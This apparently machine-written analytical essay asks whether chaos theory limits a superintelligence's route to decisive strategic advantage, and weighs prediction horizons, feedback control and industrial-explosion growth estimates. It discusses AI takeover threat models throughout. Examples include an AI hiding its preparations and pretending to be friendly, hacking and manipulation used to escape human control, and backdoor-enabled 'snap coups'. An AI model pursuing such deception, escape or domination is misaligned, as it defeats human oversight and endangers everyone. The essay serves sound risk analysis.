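# Whether the capabilities needed for decisive advantage run through chaotic domains

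## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Chaos theory is the mathematical study of systems, such as the weather, that follow exact rules but cannot be predicted far ahead, because a tiny error about the present grows into a large error about the future. Some writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether these limits, which apply to any intelligence, would stop a superintelligence from dominating the world. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly all mental work.

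One view is that the capabilities needed for decisive advantage mostly lie outside chaotic domains. On this view, an AI, or the people in command of one, would gain the upper hand by writing software, building factories, designing molecules and putting machines to work. Engineers can make such things behave the same way every time, despite the chaos around them. Nobody can forecast the weather over a factory two months ahead, but a roof keeps most weather from affecting the work inside. A short essay on this side, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, argues that sceptics would have to rule out every route that avoids the chaotic systems or brings them under control.

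The other answer is that any plan for world domination must eventually go beyond engineering and deal with armies, governments, markets and ecosystems. In these domains, a small accident or one person's decision can have large effects, and extra intelligence may help much less than it does in chess. People who hold this view can be quite optimistic about AI's engineering ability but doubt that even brilliant engineering would be enough to control the world.

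The two sides agree on nearly all of the mathematics of chaos, but they disagree about how many of the capabilities needed for decisive advantage involve chaotic systems.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Mathematicians and scientists have never settled on one definition of chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives counterexamples to several candidates. For this dispute, it is enough to define chaos as the behaviour of a rule-governed, bounded system in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. "Rule-governed" means that exactly the same start always leads to the same future. "Bounded" means that the system stays within a limited range, as the temperature in London does. Without this condition, a savings account would count as chaotic, since the gap between two accounts that open a penny apart at the same interest rate also grows exponentially.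 In a chaotic system, the differences grow but the bounds fold the paths back over one another, so histories that began side by side can end up almost anywhere in the range.

Sensitive dependence, popularly known as the butterfly effect, is the growth of small initial differences into large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made it famous with a simple 1963 model of convection.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which small differences grow. Because it is an average, an error can shrink on some steps even when λ is positive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an error grows by a factor of 4, then 3, then shrinks to a third of its size, which makes the forecast more accurate on that step, and then grows by factors of 4 and 2. After five steps it is 32 times its original size, the same as if it had doubled each time, so λ is ln 2, or about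 0.69 per step.

If two states start a distance d0 apart, their distance after a time t is roughly

d(t) = d0 · exp(λt)

Now suppose a forecaster can live with an error of at most D. The forecast stays useful until d(t) reaches D. Setting d0 · exp(λT) equal to D, dividing by d0 and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) · ln(D/d0)

When D is about as wide as the system's ordinary range, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast of the system's exact state is no better than one based on its long-run statistics. Beyond the horizon, a weather forecast is no better than looking up what is normal for the date. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, put the horizon for weather at about ten days, and other writers say two weeks.

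The horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error d0, so cutting that error by a factor of k adds (ln k)/λ to the horizon, however long it was before. In a hypothetical system where errors double every day, instruments ten times as accurate extend the horizon by 3.3 days, and a further tenfold improvement adds another 3.3. To see a whole month further, the forecaster has to shrink the initial error about a billionfold. The review *Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, concludes that in general λ essentially determines the horizon, while the initial error and the tolerance matter very little. Because λ is a property of the system, a more intelligent forecaster can build better instruments and models but can't change λ by thinking harder.

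Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that the formula holds only while both errors are tiny. Prediction is even more limited in a turbulent fluid. Lorenz argued in 1969 that some fluids with motion on many scales have a prediction horizon that no improvement in measurement can lengthen.

A rough calculation shows how this is possible. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, and the turnover time is proportional to the two-thirds power of an eddy's size. Suppose an error takes about one turnover to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as big. Then each time the forecaster halves the size of the smallest eddy they can measure, the forecast gains only 63% as much time as it did from the previous halving. Even with endless halvings, the gains add up to only about 2.7 turnovers of the largest eddy. In ordinary chaos, a longer forecast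 requires vastly more precise measurements, but in this kind of fluid no amount of precision can extend the forecast past that limit.

Chaotic systems can still be predicted in some ways, and the encyclopedia calls the idea that they are wholly unpredictable a myth. Weather forecasts for the next day are good. The statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable long after its exact state has become unpredictable, which is why people can plan a summer holiday in January. Heninger and Johnson accept this and add that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. They also note harder cases, in which the statistics drift unpredictably or the system can settle into different patterns depending on how it starts.

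### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The most debated example is a pinball table. Jeffrey Heninger worked it out in March 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, the bounces are perfect, and the aim is to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

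Suppose two launches differ very slightly, so that the first ball strikes a disk at a distance b from dead centre and the second at b + db. Since b = R sin θ, where θ is the angle at which the ball meets the surface, the two angles differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ). A ball leaves a surface at the angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles this difference and the paths diverge at an angle of 2dθ. After crossing the gap, the balls are at least 2L·dθ apart. Because cos θ is never more than 1, that distance is at least (2L/R)·db. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5.

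So every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, and 5¹² is about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom grows to at least 2.4 cm after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk. If one ball then hit a disk dead centre, a second ball that had started an atom's width away would miss it. The horizon formula gives the same answer. λ is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce, and ln(2 cm / 10⁻¹⁰ m) divided by 1.61 is just under 12.

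A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre controls the ball for a little over three bounces. A launcher a million times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, controls it for twelve. Each thousandfold improvement in accuracy adds ln 1000 / ln 5, or about four, bounces, whatever the starting accuracy.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone would allow a real pinball, which weighs about 80 grams, to be aimed millions of times more finely than an atom's width. Heninger (2023) is therefore wrong to say that the principle sets the limit at an atom's width. Heat and the unevenness of real surfaces limit the precision well before the principle does. Heninger's error hardly matters, because the prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Aiming at the true quantum limit would move the horizon from about 12 bounces to about 22.

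Heninger and Johnson use "headroom" to mean the gap between human skill at a task and the best skill physically possible. Headroom can be small because a task is easy, as with tic-tac-toe, which people already play almost perfectly. It can also be small because a task is so hard that even the best possible player does badly, as with forecasting the ball among the disks. Heninger suggests that a superintelligence with sharper cameras and better-machined parts might beat people at predicting the ball eight bounces out, but would then reach the same limit.

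He adds that professional players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim, and send it up a ramp that returns it to the flipper. Critics responded to this point in the comments on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong. They accepted the geometry but rejected the step from "nobody can predict the ball" to "nobody can play well". One reviewer repeated a claim that professionals can go days without losing a ball. The critics have a point, because the twelve-bounce limit applies to a ball that nobody touches after launch, not to one whose course a player keeps correcting.

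### What counts as dominating the world

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Heninger and Johnson use a stronger notion, a mind with as much cognitive ability, memory and computing power as one likes, bound only by the laws of physics, because whatever limits that mind also limits any weaker one. For the question of dominance, it is enough to suppose an AI that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive work but is bound by physical law. Such an AI has to measure things, and its measurements have errors, unlike the intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knew the position of every particle and every force at one instant and was uncertain of nothing.

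Bostrom also coined the term "decisive strategic advantage". An agent has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Sotala (2018) in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the threshold changes over time, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require being safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

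Causing a catastrophe is much easier than gaining a decisive advantage. Sotala coined the term "major strategic advantage" for a position strong enough to put human society at catastrophic risk, which he defines as serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. Anyone who commands a large nuclear arsenal already has such a position, without superhuman intelligence. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without gaining dominance, for example if it wrecked civilisation and was destroyed in the process.

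The chaos argument applies much more strongly to domination than to catastrophe. Someone who wants to rule has to keep events within a fairly narrow range for years while other people try to push them out of it, whereas many different courses of events would suit someone who wants to cause ruin. So even if the sceptics were entirely right about domination, most of the risk of catastrophe would remain.

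It also matters who holds the advantage. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects whoever first builds a superintelligence to keep control of it and overpower everyone else. The "extinction" camp expects the AI to escape human control and destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much of human work without enabling anyone to seize the world. The paper also raises the possibility of "snap coups", in which a small group inside the winning country, perhaps a single engineer with a hidden way into the system, turns it against the state that paid for it.

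These candidates start with very different resources. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader proposed the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945 as a near-example of a decisive advantage. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and industry. Grace thought American domination plausible, but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world and that a small group within the bomb project would have found it hard to do the same. A state already has an army, factories and taxpayers, while a lone AI or a handful of conspirators would first have to acquire such things, and politics and luck could matter a lot at that stage.

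### How the dispute arose

The sceptics dispute a claim in Bostrom's book, which lists cognitive "superpowers", such as hacking and strategizing, that could allow an AI to become dominant. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman disputed the claim about strategizing in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but argue that long-range strategy is different because the world is too unpredictable for it to help much.

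They call the world "chaotic", and a footnote explains that they don't mean it meets every formal requirement of chaos, though sensitivity to initial conditions is crucial. The whole debate uses the term this loosely. One can calculate λ for a pinball among disks and use it to find the prediction horizon, but nobody has a λ for a parliament. Arguments about wars and elections therefore have to rest on analogy and on how well people have actually forecast such things, so they are less certain than the pinball calculation.

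The mathematics entered the dispute in the spring of 2023, when AI Impacts published an investigation that included the pinball piece. Its conclusions were fairly modest. Heninger and Johnson claimed that some abilities have ceilings, and that people might be harder to manipulate if chaos in the brain makes some of their behaviour impossible to predict. They left open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

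A common reply is that the argument proves too much. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the same reasoning, applied to humans, would show that they can't make plans that work, which they plainly can. This refutes any version of the argument on which chaos makes planning hopeless. It is weaker against the narrower claim that chaos prevents domination, because no person or state has ever dominated the whole world, so the human record can't show that domination is possible despite chaos.

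## What it means for a goal to depend on a chaotic system

People can carry out long plans in a chaotic world because touching a chaotic system is different from depending on its exact course. A cargo ship spends its whole voyage in the weather, which nobody can forecast more than about two weeks ahead, and shipping companies still publish timetables months in advance. Chaos blocks a goal only when four things are true at once:

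1. Success turns on the system's exact state, and not just on its averages.
2. The prediction horizon is shorter than the delay before the action takes effect.
3. Nobody pursuing the goal can correct the course of events on the way.
4. The target is narrow, so that only a small share of the system's possible states would count as success.

If any of these four conditions is false, a planner may be able to get around the chaos. Otherwise, the plan can succeed only by luck. Beyond the prediction horizon, the planner knows only the system's long-run statistics, so the chance of success is the share of time the system spends inside the target. A more intelligent planner can't raise that chance without changing the system or the plan.

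### A ship, a die and a vote

A ship can complete a ten-day Atlantic crossing even though the forecast its captain read in port is nearly worthless by the end of the voyage. Shipbuilders design hulls for the statistical range of waves that the ocean usually produces. The captain also gets a new forecast every day, and at 15 knots the ship covers about 670 km in that time, enough to go around many storms. The voyage still succeeds if the ship arrives six hours late.

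A salvage crew would be much worse off if it needed a flat calm on a single date fixed three months ahead, in waters that are calm one day in twenty. Its chance would be 5%, and a superintelligence that had already allowed for the season could not choose a better date. If the crew could instead wait on site and start on any calm day that summer, it would very probably get one.

An ordinary throw of a die meets all four conditions. The thrower wants one face out of six, the result depends on exactly how the die tumbles, and nobody can touch it after it leaves the hand. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives dice as an example of a technology that uses sensitive dependence. But a slightly different goal can depend much less on how the die tumbles. A casino cares about averages, and 95% of the time it can expect between about 143 and 190 sixes in 1,000 throws. A player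 who wins on anything except a six wins 83% of the time. A cheat can also change the odds by loading the die, even without being able to predict how it will tumble.

The single vote that decides an election is harder to classify. One vote can change the result of a tied count, but this isn't sensitive dependence, because the vote's effect doesn't grow over time. Whether one vote matters depends on the margin, the distance between a system's present state and the point at which its outcome would change. If the margin is one vote, a voter missing a bus can decide the election. Chaos may have affected who missed the bus, and nobody could have predicted that months earlier.

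A campaign can avoid this problem by building a bigger margin. If a million people vote independently and each choice is close to a coin toss, chance typically moves the lead by about 1,000 votes. A campaign that tilts the odds enough to expect a lead of 5,000 votes, or half a percent of the total, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of losing. A safe margin is harder to get in a real election, because a storm or a scandal moves many voters together and the rival campaign is also trying to build a lead.

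### Plans with and without correction

An open-loop plan is fixed in advance and carried out without correction, like the throw of a die. In closed-loop control, someone repeatedly corrects their actions using new measurements, as the ship's captain does.

On the pinball table, each bounce multiplies an error by about five. Suppose a camera can locate the ball to within 0.1 mm and a device can nudge it. The error grows to 0.5 mm after one bounce, 2.5 mm after two and 12.5 mm after three, which is still less than the 20 mm radius of a disk. A fourth bounce without correction would take it to 62.5 mm. But if the device measures the ball again after every third bounce and puts it back on course to within 0.1 mm, the error never exceeds 12.5 mm, however long the game lasts.

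Without correction, a launcher that had to control the ball for 100 bounces would need to be accurate to about 10⁻⁷² metres, far smaller than an atom. With correction, the device only has to predict three bounces ahead at a time, so an accuracy of 0.1 mm is enough, provided that the device can achieve it 33 times.

Faster correction can also make up for imprecise measurement and limited force. A device that corrects the ball after every bounce has to move it only 0.5 mm at a time, instead of 12.5 mm. It could even use a camera accurate to only 1 mm, since the error would grow to just 5 mm before the next correction. With the same camera, a device that waited for two bounces would have an error of 25 mm and might miss the disk.

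AI Impacts describes an open-loop plan that chaos does rule out. In some stories about superintelligence, an AI locked in a box says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, and a long chain of consequences ends with nanofactories that can kill everyone. Somewhere along the chain, events would pass through a chaotic system whose outcome the AI could not have predicted. This objection is much weaker if the AI can stay in touch with its helpers and change their instructions as events unfold.

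### How much information control needs

According to the data-rate theorem in control theory, corrections can hold an unstable system in place only if the controller receives information about the system at least as fast as the instability creates uncertainty.

On the pinball table, each bounce makes the range of places where the ball might be five times as wide. To shrink the range to its old width, the controller has to learn which fifth of it contains the ball, which takes at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per bounce. If the controller gets only 2 bits, it can distinguish only four possibilities, so the range grows fivefold with each bounce and shrinks fourfold with each measurement. After 20 bounces, the range is about 87 times as wide as at the start. With 3 bits per bounce, it shrinks overall.

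Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, give the theorem for a linear system, one that responds in proportion to whatever disturbs it. If errors grow by a factor a at each step, the controller can stabilise the system only if it receives R bits per step, where

R > log₂ a

Many systems are unstable in several directions. *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, by Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, gives the general condition, which sums the requirements for all the unstable directions. Directions in which errors shrink by themselves add nothing to the sum.

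The total amount of data required can be small. If an atmosphere had a million separate directions of instability, and errors in each doubled once a day, the minimum would be a million bits a day, about as much data as a small photograph. Sending that much data is easy, but it would be far harder to build instruments that captured the right million bits and machines that could push the air in a million different ways.

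The classical theorem assumes perfect measurements and a link that can carry only limited information to the controller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* that the same minimum applies to the information the sensors supply. If they supply too little, no method of processing their readings can make up for it. A superintelligence would therefore face the same minimum as any other controller, although it might design better sensors or extract more information from the readings it had.

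Minero and colleagues also considered links that fail at random. If the error grows fivefold between messages, their condition implies that the average squared error stays finite only if fewer than one message in 25 is lost, even if the messages that arrive carry unlimited data. Each lost message lets the squared error grow 25-fold, so occasional runs of losses can make the average grow without limit.

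These results need some care when applied to chaotic systems of this kind, which are nonlinear. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that holding a nonlinear system near one point is a fundamentally different problem from keeping it within a region or bringing it back from anywhere. The simple formula still applies to holding it near a point. So the figure of 2.3 bits applies to a ball already close to its intended path, and recovering a ball that has strayed from it may take more bits.

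### Steering chaos with small pushes

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* that small pushes can turn chaotic motion into regular motion. Their method relies on the infinitely many unstable periodic orbits that a chaotic system typically contains. An undisturbed system would repeat such an orbit forever, but the slightest disturbance makes it leave, much as a pencil balanced on its point falls over. A chaotic system repeatedly comes close to these orbits and then moves away again.

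The operator first records the system for long enough to find some of the orbits, and chooses the most useful one. They then measure how fast the system leaves that orbit and how the orbit shifts when they change an adjustable setting, such as a voltage. Finally, they wait until the system happens to come close to the orbit, and then adjust the setting slightly on each pass to keep it there.

Claussen (2002), in *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems*, sets out the arithmetic for one dimension. Let x be the system's distance from the orbit on one pass, a the factor by which that distance would grow by the next pass, and m the effect of turning the knob by one unit. If the operator turns the knob by r, the next distance is

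a·x + m·r

Setting r to −a·x/m makes this zero. The measurements are never perfect, so a small distance remains and the operator repeats the correction on the next pass.

Because the knob can move only a little, the method works only when x is small. Gentler pushes mean a longer wait for x to become small enough. Ott and colleagues tested this on the Hénon map, a simple equation that mathematicians often use to study chaos. Their formula implies that pushes a tenth as strong make the average wait about 15 times as long.

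*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists real objects on which the method also works: a metal ribbon in a magnetic field, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction. In the laboratory, experimenters can observe systems like these for as long as they like and adjust them at will.

Control is hard without those advantages. The operator needs a good model of how the system behaves near the chosen orbit. Ott and colleagues did not require the underlying equations, since the operator can build the model from a record of past behaviour. But the system has to return to nearly the same state many times while someone records it, which a laser does readily and a war does not.

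Measurements also have to arrive quickly. Claussen found that if they arrive one pass late, the unmodified method fails if errors at least double with each pass, so it could not control the system under fivefold growth. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, avoided this by calculating each push one or more cycles ahead. But the measurement error keeps growing during those cycles, so a slower controller needs a more precise instrument.

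The operator must also keep access to the system, because the orbit remains unstable and the system drifts away from it soon after the pushes stop. Ott and colleagues found that random noise can knock the system off the orbit even while the pushes continue. The system then wanders chaotically until it next comes close to the orbit. The method is useful only if this happens rarely enough that the system spends most of its time under control.

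### Whether intelligence can steer what it cannot predict

Critics of the pinball argument often reply that intelligence is for steering the world as well as predicting it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes a remark it attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann, "What we cannot predict, we shall control". Its example is the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. It can swing chaotically when left alone, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright.

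This works without anyone measuring the pendulum, so an open-loop plan can sometimes succeed by removing the chaos. However, such a plan tends to give the operator less choice. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015), a study of how to keep a spacecraft in orbit, notes that regular or random shaking can settle a chaotic system into a repeating pattern, but that the operator cannot choose which one.

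Sensitive dependence can even help someone control a system. Ott and colleagues pointed out that small pushes can move a chaotic system onto any of a large number of orbits, whereas a system with one stable cycle hardly responds to them. A small deliberate act can therefore have a large effect, provided that someone knows where to apply it and can make further adjustments.

The steering reply holds for pinball, but steering requires continuous contact with the system. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their efforts daily as new uncertainties grew. If they lost contact for a month, the weather would no longer show any effect of their plan.

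A controller also needs the right kind of contact with the system. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) argues that it must be able to send the same kind of signals as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and do so in less than the Lyapunov time, the time in which a small error grows about 2.7-fold. This speed requirement is stricter than necessary. On the pinball table, the Lyapunov time is about 0.6 of a bounce, but a controller with a good camera can wait three bounces before acting.

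The requirement about the kind of signal is more serious. If a person's behaviour depended on the random motion of atoms in the brain, a controller would have to make atom-scale corrections inside that brain, and talking to the person would not be enough. Nobody knows whether chaos in the brain amplifies such tiny disturbances enough to affect behaviour. One reason to doubt it, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the brain has so much parallel wiring that a change in one neuron's firing is unlikely to spread far.

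Other people may be steering the same system. Suppose someone secretly nudges the pinball by 0.1 mm, expecting the change to grow to 12.5 mm in three bounces. A second player who checks the ball after every bounce will find it 0.5 mm off course and put it back. The second player doesn't need to know who nudged the ball or why, and can be much less intelligent than the first. Opponents can also make some of their choices by rolling dice, which the first player can't predict. To overcome them, the first player has to push harder than they can correct, act faster than they do, or remove them from the game. A superintelligence might well manage any of these, but tiny nudges work best when nobody else is monitoring the system and correcting it.

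### Other reasons why plans fail

Chaos is only one of the reasons plans fail, and intelligence helps much more with some of the others. A ship might hit a rock through ignorance, because the rock was missing from the charts, and a survey would have prevented the accident. Complexity might also cause confusion at a port, where thousands of containers have to move in the right order. A better program or a faster computer may solve that problem, since small errors in it don't necessarily grow.

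Chaos also differs from randomness. A perfect measurement of a chaotic system's starting state would in principle be enough to predict its future. In a truly random process, which is how most physicists regard radioactive decay, identical starts can end differently, so even a perfect measurement would not settle the outcome. For some deterministic systems, no general method can work out whether they will ever reach a given state, even from a perfectly known start. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) connects such limits to unanswerable questions long known in mathematics and computer science.

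Rare extreme events are dangerous because they make averages misleading. Suppose an engineer designs a harbour wall using 50 years of records. If a great flood comes once every 200 years on average, there is a 78% chance that the records don't include one. A planner who relies on averages to avoid predicting a chaotic system can therefore still fail badly. More intelligence may help, for example by working out from physics how high the water could rise, but it can't supply data from the centuries before the records began.

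A plan may also face opponents, who, unlike a storm, react to what the planner does. They look for whatever the plan relies on and try to take it away. Traders can have a similar effect without meaning to, since a pattern in prices tends to vanish once enough of them exploit it.

These distinctions affect how much we can learn from history about the limits of a superintelligence. If an invasion failed because the general didn't know how many troops the enemy had, a better-informed general might have won, and the failure is no evidence that chaos protects anyone. If it failed because of a storm that nobody could have foreseen when the fleet had to sail, the failure is much better evidence that it does. But an opponent can also defeat a plan without any chaos. In chess the rules are exact and both players see the whole board, yet a beginner's plans fail against a grandmaster, and the more intelligent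 side has the advantage.

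## The argument that dominance can be reached by engineering

The engineering argument holds that an AI, or a group commanding one, could come to dominate the world mainly by building things, without having to forecast wars, elections or markets far ahead. It has three premises:

1. Engineers choose designs that behave predictably, so what they build mostly avoids chaos.
2. Engineering can make one actor overwhelmingly more productive and technically advanced than everyone else.
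3. An actor with that much superiority can dominate the world.

AI Impacts, which stresses the limits of prediction, also observes that designed objects tend not to be chaotic, because predictable things are easier to design. For example, an engineer can make a solid part run along a track. Fluids are harder to constrain, and engineers sometimes want turbulence, as when they mix chemicals. But AI Impacts expects any intelligent designer or planner to lean towards the less chaotic options. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay similarly argued that an obedient AI, if asked to solve people's problems, would look for plans that didn't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Real software, factories and molecules may be less orderly than this suggests, but the argument requires only that enough of them are orderly.

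### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's list of cognitive superpowers helps test how much an AI could do without long-range prediction. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary from Katja Grace's online reading group, gives the six skills and their uses. An AI has a superpower only if its skill substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. The last column below is a rough judgement based on whether an AI could test its work and correct mistakes before they mattered.

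| Superpower | What an AI could use it for | Need for long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Low: it can test each new version |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Low: most failed experiments cost little |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Low for one break-in, higher for staying hidden for years |
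| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on a takeover | Low in manufacturing, high in financial speculation |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support, encouraging chosen courses of action | Low within a conversation, high for its effects on a whole society |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | High |

The engineering argument works best for an actor that needs little strategy or manipulation. In the takeover scenario the reading group describes, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and then acts in the open. The secret stage would require a lot of strategy and manipulation, because the AI would be hiding from its makers. A government that already owned factories and laboratories would have much less need to hide.

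The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the same summary, doubts that a large gain in intelligence has to bring a large gain in power. He points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, yet no animal gained power like ours. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison.

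In a comment on Heninger and Johnson's essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes an AI that would be powerful even if Davis were right. It could imitate 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, running at 100 times human speed, working together and controlling trillions of robot bodies around the world. These workers couldn't forecast the weather a month ahead or follow a pinball through 30 bounces. But they would do as much thinking as a population more than 100,000 times the size of today's, and they could try thousands of chip designs at once and discard the ones that failed. Byrnes concludes that an AI could go well beyond human abilities without being omniscient.

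His example takes the robots for granted, though, and someone would have to build them.

### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how fast machines could multiply once AI can do human work, and describes three stages of that growth. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate mental work before physical work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. They also expect physical growth to be slower at first, since a company can copy a program millions of times much sooner than it can build millions of robots.

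The first is AI-directed human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches what they do, advises them and coordinates whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make individual workers about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better management could multiply productivity by another three, roughly the gap between top firms and average ones. People who had lost desk jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a one-time gain of about tenfold. This may count some gains twice, because top firms probably owe part of their lead to having better workers.

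In the next stage, robot factories run without human labour. A network of factories makes the parts, the machines that make the parts, and eventually more factories, so no single robot has to copy itself. The final stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build a very wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect machines to shrink because small things, such as bacteria, can reproduce faster than large ones.

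The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. To estimate how fast self-replicating factories could double, Davidson and Hadshar start with American manufacturing, which each year adds value worth about half its stock of buildings and equipment. If it made only buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think AI management would speed this up by more than construction delays would slow it down, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

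They also calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 humanoid that worked day and night, at twice the pace of an average worker, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and earn back its cost in five months. But someone would also have to build new factories, which would be extremely expensive to do in weeks. After allowing for this and for cheaper mental labour, they again estimate about a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar payback calculation but treats the result as a soft lower bound on growth, since outside investors could buy robots faster than the robots paid for themselves.

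Davidson and Hadshar are not entirely consistent about the first doublings. They write "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of an appendix.

### How the doublings speed up

If robot technology stayed the same, the number of robots would keep doubling at the same pace. But manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, and if the cost of making a robot halved, the number of robots would grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable data on how quickly robot costs fall, so they use data from other industries. Across the whole economy, costs halve after about three doublings of production. Computer chips improved much faster, but they are an outlier. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

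Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. After 12 doublings, or about 5.6 years, there are 4,096 times as many robots and the next doubling takes three weeks. Growth reaches this pace in less than two years at the fast end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, and in more than nine at the slow end.

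Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast robots could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days in ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks, so they think robot doublings might eventually take days or weeks. They also extend the learning curve to the point at which robots would use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. There would then be a billion times as many robots as the humanoids built so far. At that point, their middle estimate of the doubling time is a few hours, and their most aggressive is less than a second. These last two estimates are not very reliable, because they extend the learning curve so far.

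Davidson and Hadshar call their work a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They warn that the whole process would slow down if factories or some other essential equipment improved more slowly than robots. They guess that raw materials would not be a lasting limit, but want more research on this.

### Later estimates and a critic

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. He estimates that it would double about once a year, even with 2017 production methods and no new technology.

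An example with invented numbers shows why automation matters so much for growth. Suppose that $100 worth of machinery can produce $80 worth of new machinery a year, and that $10 worth wears out. If people consume four-fifths of the output, roughly as they do today, only $16 is left to reinvest. The stock then grows by 6% a year and takes 12 years to double. If the owners reinvest everything, it grows by 70% a year and doubles in 16 months. Reinvesting everything would achieve little today, because nobody would be available to run the extra machines.

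Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has plenty of robots. Starting from today's economy, he expects total production to take several years to double. Doubling would also take longer if people consumed half the output (20 months) or gave up fossil fuels (closer to two years). But a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his longer series, gives a central estimate of four to eight months for each doubling, assuming that producers build cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and choose the cheapest methods from any period since 1947.

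Binder's result is close to Davidson and Hadshar's but only partly independent, because they thank him for helping to suggest their factory-based method. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed a wider body of theory and also concluded that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research.

Full automation might take a long time to arrive. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes up the old observation that tasks people find easy, such as clearing a table, are often hard for machines. In its numerical example, AI automates mental work after about 11.5 years but physical work only after about 92. The example assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as mental work, and that the supply grows by only 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year, physical automation would take about 27 years.

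A few tasks that machines can't do might also limit production. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, they could leave the others to machines and concentrate on that one, so production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

### Races between growing economies

Suppose that one actor has 10% of world industry and doubles it every year, while the other 90% grows by 3% a year. The actor catches up with everyone else combined after t years, when

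0.1 · 2^t = 0.9 · 1.03^t

Rearranging gives (2/1.03)^t = 9, so t is ln 9 / ln(2/1.03), or about 3.3 years. If the actor's growth rate is one fifth lower, each doubling takes 15 months and the actor catches up after about 4.2 years. A forecaster who made this error would still predict the correct winner and would miss the date by less than a year.

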